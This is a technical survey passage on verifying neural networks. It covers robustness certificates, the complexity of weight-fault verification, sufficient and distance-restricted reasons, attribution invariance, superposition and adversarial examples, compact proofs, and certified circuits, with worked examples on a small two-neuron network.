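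Suppose we change the banded example so that x2 might be exactly 0 for every input. If it is, no small network can match all the labels. If x2 is slightly above 0 for class 1, a small network can. An algorithm that has read a million zeros after the decimal point of x2 still cannot distinguish the two cases, which have different correct answers.

The difficult training sets in this theorem depend on the algorithm, so the theorem does not give a single dataset on which every method fails. Real datasets also consist of numbers with finitely many digits, which a computer can read in full. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against the general inference that a stable network can be computed because it exists than against training on any particular dataset. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether suitable training methods could compute stable networks if the architecture could vary.

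### When the weights can change

The certificates so far assume that the computer stores and uses the weights exactly. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in memory, and analogue chips represent every weight only approximately. A certificate for these cases must prove that the class for a fixed input stays the same when the weights change.

For the two-neuron network, suppose each of the nine parameters can be wrong by up to δ. At (1, 0.5), the first neuron receives at least 1.5 − 2.5δ, and its outgoing weight is at least 1 − δ. The output bias can fall to −δ. While δ is at most 0.2, the second neuron stays off, and the lowest possible output is

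(1 − δ)(1.5 − 2.5δ) − δ.

When δ is above 0.2, the second neuron can turn on, and the lowest output becomes 2 − 7δ. The class therefore stays the same as long as δ is below 2/7 (about 0.29). At (0.5, 0.1), the limit is about 0.038.

The product (1 − δ)(1.5 − 2.5δ) contains a δ² term because an uncertain weight multiplies a value that depends on other uncertain weights. When only the input changes, the weights are known constants, so no such product arises and the network is linear wherever the same neurons are on.

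Wurm proved that such products make verification much harder. Deciding whether some weights within their permitted ranges and some allowed input can produce an output in an unsafe set is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger.

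The result holds even if every neuron uses the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged. With fixed weights, such a network computes a linear function, and linear programming quickly solves all the usual verification problems. So the difficulty in this case comes entirely from multiplying uncertain quantities.

The proof turns equations into a network. It starts from a problem known to be complete for this class, in which each variable must lie in a given interval and each constraint has the form a + b = c or ab = 1. The network has one input, fixed at 1, so a neuron that receives it through an uncertain weight a has the value a. Sums need only a condition on the outputs. For ab = 1, the proof introduces another uncertain weight q and uses it in two places:

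- on an edge from the input, which produces q
- on an edge from the neuron with value a, which produces qa

The unsafe set then requires the first of these values to equal b and the second to equal 1, which together force ab = 1. For example, the constraints ab = 1 and a + a = b have only one positive solution, a = 1/√2, so the only dangerous fault in the corresponding network is an irrational weight. Any solvable system of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a rational solution, so existing verifiers based on linear arithmetic cannot simply treat the weights as additional unknowns.

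Making the hardware more precise does not remove the worst-case difficulty. The problem remains complete even when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows, at a rate of any fixed power of the number of weights. Wurm also asks the opposite question, whether every permitted choice of weights is safe. For ReLU networks, this problem is complete for the corresponding "for all" class, but its complexity for identity activations is open.

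The proof relies on some weights appearing on two edges. Convolutional networks reuse weights in this way, so a single memory fault can affect many connections. The complexity is unknown if every weight appears only once and has its own range. It is also unknown if only one weight can be wrong, which is the natural model of a single bit flip.

This is a worst-case result, so verification may still succeed on particular networks. Interval propagation works with uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs, as in the calculation for the two-neuron network. Ladner and colleagues mention that the latest version of NNV, one of the competition's verifiers, can consider changes to weights. But intervals can fail to certify a safe network. The usual remedy is to split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active, but with uncertain weights those cases are no longer linear. Wurm notes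 that engineers currently protect stored weights with redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of relying on verification.

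## Does solving one of the three problems solve another?

Solving one of the three problems does not generally solve another. For each pair of problems, there are small networks with a good answer to one and a bad answer to the other. A network whose outputs are certified as stable may not have short reasons for those outputs. Knowing that no other weights compute the same function does not necessarily make a network easier to explain or harder to fool. A few narrower connections do hold. The most useful is that any robustness verifier can be used to find reasons for a network's outputs.

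### Short reasons and large radii

At the input (0.51, 0), the two-neuron network outputs 0.02 and gives class 1. If x1 stays at 0.51, the output is at least 0.02 for every permitted x2, so feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason for the class. But lowering x1 by 0.01 brings the output to 0 and changes the class, so the safe radius in the maximum norm is 0.01. At (0.5001, 0), feature 1 alone is still a sufficient reason, but the safe radius is 0.0001.

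A sufficient reason holds its own features exactly fixed, so {1} does not show how close x1 is to a value that would change the class.

Robustness doesn't guarantee short reasons either. Suppose a network has 100 features between 0 and 1 and gives class 1 when they add up to more than 50, which takes a single hidden neuron. When every feature equals 1, lowering them all by r gives a total of 100 − 100r, which stays above 50 for every r below 0.5, so the safe radius is 0.5. The safe radius is also 0.5 when every feature equals 0. No classifier that gives these two inputs different classes can have a radius above 0.5 at both, because the point halfway between them is 0.5 from each.

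Yet fixing 50 features at 1 does not force class 1, because the other 50 can all be 0, which makes the total exactly 50. Every sufficient reason at the all-ones input therefore contains 51 features. Any 51 features form one, so there are about 10^29 such reasons.

When features are binary and distance is the number of features flipped, checking an input's robustness also shows whether it has a short contrastive reason. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the class, so an input is robust within k flips exactly when it has no contrastive reason of k or fewer features. Any contrastive reason for a very robust input must therefore include many features.

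A robust input can have long or short sufficient reasons. If class 1 requires at least 51 of 100 features to be on, the input with every feature on is robust to up to 49 flips, and its sufficient reasons each contain 51 features. If class 1 requires at least one feature to be on, the same input is robust to up to 99 flips, and any single feature is a sufficient reason.

### What unique weights add

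Identifiable weights guarantee neither robustness nor short reasons. Take a network with one hidden neuron and 100 inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + … + x100 − 99.99).

The function is flat on one side of a single crease and rises on the other. This shape determines the neuron up to rescaling, so the weights are identifiable. At the input with every feature equal to 1, f = 0.01 and the class is 1. Lowering every feature by 0.0001 changes the class, so the safe radius is 0.0001. Setting any one feature to 0 also changes the class, so the only sufficient reason is the complete input.

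A network can also be explainable and robust without being identifiable. If the second neuron of the two-neuron network has an outgoing weight of 0, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the function. At (1, 0.5), this network has a radius of 0.5 and feature 1 as its only sufficient reason, just like the original.

Even knowing all the reasons and radii at every input would not be enough to determine the weights. Both depend only on the class the network assigns to each input, and different weights can give the same classes, as in the earlier example of label-only extraction from the two-neuron network.

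Someone who has the weights can in principle calculate every reason and radius, though this may take far too long. Knowing that the weights are unique doesn't help, since any other weights for the same function would give the same answers. Wurm notes, in reviewing earlier work, that access to the weights also doesn't ensure that anyone can detect hidden behaviour in a network.

### Certificates that depend on the weights

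Reordering or rescaling neurons leaves f unchanged, so it can't change the true radius at any input. But it can change the radius that some methods certify. For example, the quick Lipschitz bound, which multiplies one limit per layer, depends on how the weights are scaled.

Suppose we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weight by λ. If every feature moves by at most r, the first neuron's total input changes by at most 3λr and the second's by at most 2r. The output then changes by at most (1/λ + 1) times the larger of these, or (1/λ + 1) · max(3λ, 2) · r. Since f(1, 0.5) = 1.5, the certified radius at that point is 1.5 / ((1/λ + 1) · max(3λ, 2)).

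| λ | Limit for hidden layer | Limit for output | Product | Certified radius at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 1 (original) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 297 | 1.01 | 300 | 0.005 |

Every certificate in the table is correct, because the true radius is 0.5 in each case. But with λ = 99 the certified radius is about a hundred times smaller than the true one. Rescaling both neurons can't raise the certified radius above 0.3, because the product is never below 5. Ranking networks by this bound may therefore partly reflect the scales of their weights after training.

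Interval propagation doesn't have this problem. With a radius of 0.45 and λ = 4, the first neuron's lowest output rises from 0.15 to 0.6, and its outgoing weight of 1/4 brings the contribution back to 0.15. The same cancellation happens for every λ, so intervals still certify every radius below 0.4. The straight-line bounds on ReLU also scale in proportion to λ.

Hidden symmetries, however, can change interval bounds. In Grillo and Montúfar's counterexample with always-on neurons, one output is p = ReLU(2s + t + 1). An equivalent network computes the same output as p′ − 0.1q, where p′ = ReLU(2.1s + 1.2t + 1.1) and q = ReLU(s + 2t + 1). If s and t each range from 0 to 1, interval propagation finds the exact output range for the first network, 1 to 4. For the second, it gives 0.7 to 4.3, because it combines the lowest p′ with the highest q and the highest p′ with the lowest q. It therefore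 certifies that the output stays above 0.9 only for the first network.

Identifiability helps when verifying robustness with interval bounds. An identifiable network has no hidden symmetries, so any other weights that compute its function in the same architecture give the same bounds. A complete verifier doesn't require identifiability, because it eventually reaches the same answer for every network that computes the function.

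### Attributions that depend on the weights

An explanation can also change when the weights change but the function doesn't. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal scores. They pointed out that training can reach different weights that compute the same function, depending for example on the random starting point, and that the explanation should not depend on which weights it reaches.

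The gradient satisfies implementation invariance because the slope of a function doesn't depend on how a network computes it. Integrated gradients adds up such slopes, so it satisfies the condition too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also satisfy it.

The scores that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation assign can depend on a network's intermediate layers, not only on the function it computes. Both methods pass a score backwards from the output, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline and replaces each neuron's slope with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its total input. By the chain rule, multiplying ordinary slopes through the layers gives the slope of the whole function, but the rule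 doesn't hold in general for these ratios.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

Take the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Both networks output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

- In the first network, the total entering the last neuron rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. The first hidden neuron rises by 3 and the second by 1, so the scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
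- In the second network, the total rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The first hidden neuron rises by only 2, so the scores are 2 and −1.

Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, and layer-wise relevance propagation gives different scores for the two.

The two networks have the same architecture, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. They differ by a hidden symmetry of the kind Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied, in which a first-layer crease moves through inputs where the next layer is off. Gradually shifting the bias from one layer to the other raises DeepLIFT's score for x1 smoothly from 1.5 to 2 without changing the function.

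Reordering and rescaling do not change these DeepLIFT scores, because the factors of λ cancel. Within one architecture, the scores are therefore ambiguous only when the weights are not identifiable. A network with a different architecture could still compute the same function but have different scores.

Implementation invariance is a weak requirement, because a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it. The plain gradient can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a failure of sensitivity, and they also find it in two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation.

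Dependence on the weights is a fault in an explanation only if the explanation is meant to describe the function the network computes. A circuit is meant to describe particular neurons, so for a circuit this dependence is not a fault.

### Reasons within a limited distance

A single definition covers both sufficient reasons and robustness. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, call a set of features S sufficient within distance ε when

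∀x′: if x′ agrees with x on S and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then c(x′) = c(x).

A set of features S meets the condition if every permitted input that is within distance ε of the original input and has the same values on S gets the same prediction. If S is empty, this is the definition of robustness within ε. If ε is large enough to reach every permitted input, it is the definition of an ordinary sufficient set. A distance-restricted reason is a set that meets the condition and has no unnecessary features.

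For the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), in the maximum norm, the reason changes with the distance.

| Distance ε | Distance-restricted reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set |
| 0.6 | {1} and {2} |
| 0.7 | {1} |

At distance 0.4 the network is robust, so no feature has to stay fixed. At distance 0.6, x1 can fall to 0.4 and x2 to 0, where the class is 0. Fixing either feature at its current value prevents this, because f is at least 1 when x1 = 1 and at least 0.2 when x2 = 0.5. At distance 0.7, x1 can fall to 0.3, where the class is 0 even with x2 = 0.5, so only fixing feature 1 preserves the class. The features that need to be fixed change at distances 1/2 and 2/3.

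Suppose the two features are sensor readings. An engineer can use these reasons to decide which sensor to make reliable. If each reading could be wrong by up to 0.6, making either sensor reliable guarantees the class. If the errors could reach 0.7, only making the first sensor reliable guarantees it.

Here the number of reasons falls from two to one as the distance grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva remark that it never falls. The size of the smallest reason can never fall, because a set of features that forces the class within a larger distance also forces it within a smaller one. This size can rise quickly. For the classifier that adds up 100 features, the smallest reason at the all-ones input is empty for any distance below 0.5, but it has 17 features at 0.6 and 51 at 1.

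The algorithm for finding a reason frees one feature at a time, as it does for ordinary reasons, but each test is now a robustness query, which checks whether an adversarial example exists within ε when certain features are fixed. At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, the first query frees feature 1, holds x2 at 0.5 and finds no adversarial example, so feature 1 stays free. The second query frees both features and finds the adversarial example (0.4, 0), so feature 2 must stay fixed and the reason is {2}.

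Finding a reason therefore takes at most as many queries as there are features. Conversely, one query decides whether the empty set is a reason, which is the same as deciding robustness. Any progress in verifying robustness makes these reasons easier to find.

The method needs a verifier that can hold chosen features fixed and never misses an adversarial example. If the verifier runs out of time, the result may include unnecessary features, as with ordinary reasons.

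They tested the method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, at distances of 0.05 and 0.1. Each explanation took five queries. Earlier methods that found reasons without a distance limit had handled only a few tens of ReLUs. The provable explanations of image classifiers discussed earlier also limit the distance. De Palma and colleagues later reduced the computation by starting each query from the case-splits of the previous one, since successive queries often differ by a single feature.

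Because of this restriction, the reason is empty wherever the network is robust within ε. The user then learns that no change within ε alters the prediction, but not what the network responded to. A larger ε gives a more informative answer but makes the queries harder. On the collision-avoidance networks, reasons at distance 0.1 took longer to compute than reasons at 0.05.

### Does robust training make gradients easier to read?

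Researchers have also found a link between robustness and explainability that the definitions don't imply. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects a network's output, and is often computed from the gradient. The maps of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. Since about 2019, several groups have reported that the maps of adversarially trained networks concentrate on fewer pixels and follow the outlines of objects more closely.

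The choice of attack may explain why. If each feature can move by at most a small ε, the output can change by about

ε × (|∂f/∂x1| + … + |∂f/∂xn|).

For the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5), this is ε × (2 + 1). Training a network to resist such attacks therefore reduces the sum of the absolute slopes, and penalties of this form tend to set some slopes to exactly zero.

For example, suppose two classes differ by 1 in feature 1 and by 0.9 in feature 2, and a linear classifier w1x1 + w2x2 must separate them by 1. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values gives (1, 0), so the classifier doesn't use feature 2. Minimising the weights' Euclidean length instead gives about (0.55, 0.50), so the classifier uses both features almost equally.

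Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended this argument from linear classifiers to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their training objective combines the usual loss, a penalty for how much an attack within ε can change the output, and weight decay. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the two penalties shrink at the same rate, some sequence of the best networks converges to an optimal classifier that has the smallest combination of average absolute slope and overall complexity among all optimal classifiers. Robust training thus favours functions with sparse gradients among those that are equally accurate.

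The theorem assumes that training finds the best or nearly the best weights. The objective it analyzes matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, and it doesn't cover deeper networks. Lunk and colleagues tested deep networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and found that training against stronger attacks gave sparser gradients. Even training against weak attacks, which hardly lowered accuracy, did so. On their scale-free measure, neither weight decay alone nor training against attacks limited in Euclidean distance increased sparsity. The Euclidean result supports the explanation, because the Euclidean penalty in the example above doesn't produce zeros either.

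The gain can be small, and it can come with drawbacks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks with and without adversarial examples on FMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. They measured instability by comparing changes in the map with changes in the network's outputs, where lower values are better.

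| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity of gradient | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| FMNIST | Robust | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Robust | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |

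Robust training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, but only slightly on ImageNette. It also made them steadier when noise was added to the image. But the maps changed more relative to changes in the output. This may be partly because the measure divides by the change in output, which is smaller for a robust network.

Bhusal and colleagues reduced the instability by blurring the signals inside the network during adversarial training, with little loss of sparsity. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but their ratings don't show that the highlighted pixels guarantee the predicted class.

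A sparse gradient can leave out part of the reason. At (0.35, 0.9), both neurons of the two-neuron network are on, so f = 3x1 − 1 nearby, the gradient is (3, 0), and the map would highlight only feature 1. But if x1 stays at 0.35 and x2 falls to 0, the class changes from 1 to 0, so the only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. The input isn't robust either, since its safe radius is about 0.017.

A stable class doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The gradient is (2, 1) at (0.8, 0.79) and (3, 0) at (0.8, 0.81), so a change of 0.02 in x2 removes feature 2 from the map. Yet the class stays the same within a radius of more than 0.46 around each point. For this reason, Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat the robustness of explanations as a separate requirement. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can alter an input so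 that its explanation changes greatly but its class doesn't. It also warns that the link between robust training and legibility holds for images but not for every kind of data. In some other domains, robust networks use patterns that people don't recognise, and robust training can make explanations less faithful.

### Features that share neurons

Robustness may also be connected to how hard it is to interpret a network's internal workings. Here a "feature" is a concept the network represents, such as "contains a wheel", not an input number. A layer can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, makes individual neurons hard to interpret because each one helps represent several features.

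Superposition can also make a network easier to fool. Suppose a classifier receives evidence for four classes, in amounts a1 to a4, and should choose the class with the most. It has only two hidden neurons, so it stores classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions on one neuron, and classes 2 and 4 the same way on the other. Its scores for classes 1 and 2 are then a1 − a3 and a2 − a4. This works well when most of the amounts are zero.

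With evidence (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), the classifier correctly chooses class 1. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.04, the evidence can become (0.46, 0.44, 0.04, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.42 and class 2 wins with 0.44. The attack succeeded by adding evidence for class 3, which should have been irrelevant. With a separate neuron for each class, the prediction would have stayed correct.

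*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open whether superposition matters for this vulnerability in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in more detail. They trained networks to find the class with the most evidence after squeezing the evidence through a narrow layer. In their linear networks, the most effective small attack changes each input in proportion to how far its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction closely, with a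 cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. (A value of 1 is a perfect match.)

The match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the best direction of attack is the same for every input, and following the gradient should find it. A more informative result is that attacks designed for one network worked on another 98% of the time when the two networks' features were arranged similarly, but only 5% of the time when they were arranged differently. This could help explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data.

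Stevinson and colleagues also inserted narrow layers into transformer-based image classifiers and found that attacks had the structure they predicted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this part of the evidence consists of correlations with the directions used by the final classification layer. The experiment did not recover features from earlier layers, where superposition is harder to measure.

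*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the stronger claim that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. In support of a connection, the survey cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the estimated number of features per dimension, and reports that adversarial training lowers this estimate. If this held for large networks, the same training could make a network both more robust and easier to decompose into features. But a correlation doesn't show which causes the other, or whether training changes both separately.

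Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial weakness, but not that it is necessary. The network with one hidden neuron and 100 inputs shows that it isn't necessary. This network computes a single quantity, so no features share its neuron, yet changing each input by 0.0001 is enough to change its output class.

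## What does a provable guarantee about a network cover?

A proof about a neural network applies to particular weights θ, a set of inputs X, a property P and a kind of arithmetic:

for every x in X, the output f_θ(x), computed in the stated arithmetic, has property P.

For example, a proof about the two-neuron network covers its nine specific parameter values, the inputs within 0.48 of (1, 0.5) (x1 from 0.52 to 1 and x2 from 0.02 to 0.98), the property f > 0, and exact real-number arithmetic. If any of these changes, someone has to extend the proof or write a new one.

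Some guarantees are weaker than a proof that covers every input. A proof can show that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs without showing which ones. A guarantee based on random sampling, such as randomised smoothing, has a small chance of being wrong.

### What each proof leaves open

For each of the three problems, people can prove a result while the other two remain unsolved.

| Result | What the proof uses | What it leaves open |
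|---|---|---|
| The class is stable within r of x | The function near x | The reasons for the class, and whether other weights compute the same function |
| A set of features forces the class | The function at inputs that share those features | How far those features can move, and which neurons are responsible |
| No other weights compute this function | The function and the architecture | The reasons and the safe radius at any input |

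A robustness certificate applies only to the function it was proved for. At (0, 1), the two-neuron network gives class 0 and has a safe radius of 1/3. Suppose retraining on the restricted data discussed earlier produces g = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1), which fits those data equally well. At (0, 1), g also gives class 0, but raising x1 by 0.01 makes its output 0.02 and its class 1. The radius of 1/3 is still correct for the original network, but it does not hold for g.

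The same problem affects approximate copies, such as a network whose weights a company has rounded to save memory. Within 0.48 of (1, 0.5), the lowest output of the two-neuron network is 0.06. A copy whose outputs differ by up to 0.1 could output −0.04 there and change the class. Within 0.45, the lowest output is 0.15, so every such copy assigns the same class. A certificate can therefore transfer if someone proves that the copy's error is smaller than the margin throughout the region, since agreement on test inputs doesn't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

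### How understanding can shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing how a network works allows a shorter proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences.

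The models use attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the sequence. Gross and colleagues found that each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and that the models then copy the numbers with the most weight. In the sequence 30, 30, 31, 30, the 31 gets about 53% of the weight.

This structure reduces the number of sequences to check. Roughly, the average is most misleading when one misleading number is repeated. For 7, 23, 50, 40, it is enough to check sequences such as 7, 7, 50, 40 and 23, 23, 50, 40, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number.

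| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proven figure falls because shorter proofs assume the worst about whatever they do not calculate.

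The last two rows differ by a simple trick. Suppose the output is the sum of two parts, 10y and 10 − 10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum is never below 10. Bounding each part separately, as interval propagation does, gives 0 + 0 = 0, because the first part is smallest at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z (10.5 − 10y) into the first part. The first part is then always 10.5 and the remainder is at least −0.5, which gives the correct bound of 10.

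The three-number method saves more computation as the sequences get longer. For sequences of 20 numbers, running every case would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, an early large language model. The three-number method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The main obstacle is error with no known pattern. If ten layers each add an error of up to 0.1, a worst-case proof must allow for a total of 1, although independent random errors would typically add up to about 0.3. Gross and colleagues found that approximating several matrices separately made the bound on their combined error far larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel.

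Later work used compact proofs to compare competing explanations. Two earlier papers had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account that combines parts of both. Their program builds an idealised network from the account, calculates how far it scores the correct answer above the others, and bounds how much the real network can differ from it. The bound holds even if the account is false, though it may be weaker.

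Using the new account, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by running every case. They could not obtain a useful bound from either earlier account alone. This is good evidence that the new account captures more of those networks' structure, but another account might give an equally good proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, which could be applied to explanations found by any method.

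People had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer, and the overestimates multiply as they do in the quick Lipschitz bound. The results are useful for single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model but not for the whole model.

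### Proofs that a circuit matches the network

Researchers can also prove statements about an explanation itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit C input-robust if its output stays within δ of the whole network's output throughout a region Z:

∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ.

The neurons outside the circuit are fixed at constant values, often zero. The condition is checked by placing a copy of the circuit beside the full network, giving both the same input, and using a robustness verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

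Suppose the circuit is the first neuron of the two-neuron network, with the second fixed at zero. For inputs within 0.25 of (1, 0.5), the second neuron is always off, so the circuit matches the network exactly. For inputs within 0.4, the second neuron can output up to 0.3, so the circuit is input-robust there only if δ is at least 0.3.

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by testing sample inputs with circuits found by proving the condition at each step. They used small image networks. The circuits consisted of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, including TaxiNet, which contains images from a taxiing aircraft.

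| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proven | Time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second, but most of the circuits it produced behaved differently from the network somewhere in the region. None of the proven circuits did, by construction, and they had only a few extra parts.

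The constant values chosen for the omitted neurons can also affect the result. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a patching-robust circuit, whose output stays close to the network's when the omitted neurons take any values they could have on inputs in the region. Circuits found by setting the omitted neurons to zero or their average value, the usual choices, met this condition 33% to 63% of the time.

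A proven circuit, like a tested one, may not be unique. In one example, a network combines the outputs of six parts with XOR and computes x2. One part outputs x2, two output x1, two output "x1 XOR x2", and one always outputs 0. The first part alone is a faithful circuit. So is a pair of parts that output x1 and "x1 XOR x2", because the two copies of x1 cancel. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary part, and they have no parts in common.

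### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Circuit discovery usually starts with a collection of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a slightly different collection can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers changes to this collection rather than to an input. The procedure deletes each example with probability 0.6, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies that a part belongs to the circuit if the part appears in more than 95% of runs, after allowing for sampling error. It certifies that a part is outside the circuit if the part is absent from more than 95%, and otherwise abstains.

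For a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of examples that someone can add, remove or replace is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

which is 1 for the settings above. Adding an example can alter only the runs that keep it, which are 40% of them. A part that appeared in more than 95% of runs must therefore still appear in more than 55%.

Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that the certified decision cannot change. Their formula does not seem to support this, because it guarantees only that a majority of runs still include the part, while an unchanged decision would require more than 95% of runs to include it. Suppose a discovery method includes a neuron unless the collection contains one odd photograph. The neuron appears in every run until someone adds that photograph. It then appears only in the 60% of runs that delete the photograph, so the procedure abstains and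 the neuron leaves the certified circuit.

The method works on larger networks because it needs no verifier. On the image network ResNet-101, certified circuits contained 34% of the network's parts and recognised their class in 95% of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary circuits contained 70% of the parts and scored 83%. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

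The accuracy figures for images can be misleading because each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the whole network scored 7%, so the circuits were stable but not faithful to what the network does with those photographs.

### Neuron labels and stand-in networks

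Researchers often label a neuron with the concept that best matches its activity, such as "cat", on a sample of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error that comes from using only a sample. If the score is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured score is within

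√(log(2|C| / δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where n is the number of images and |C| is the number of candidate concepts. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label therefore scores within 4.6 points of the best label on the list.

The guarantee is only as informative as the score. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the neuron is on for 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The neuron and concept agree on 95% of images, mostly because both are absent, but only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept. Stricter scores avoid this problem but need more data. The best label on a list can also be a poor one. Their second method returns a set of possible labels with a guaranteed probability of including the right one.

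For language models, researchers usually read features from a stand-in such as a sparse autoencoder. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the lists of the 20 most active features before and after the change overlapped by only 27% at the worst layer of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the model over a continuous set that includes such changes.

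Training the stand-in to be easier to verify reduced this bound by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even so, the proof guaranteed a place in the list for only two or three of the top 20 features. The stand-in may not be the cause, since GPT-2's own predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions.

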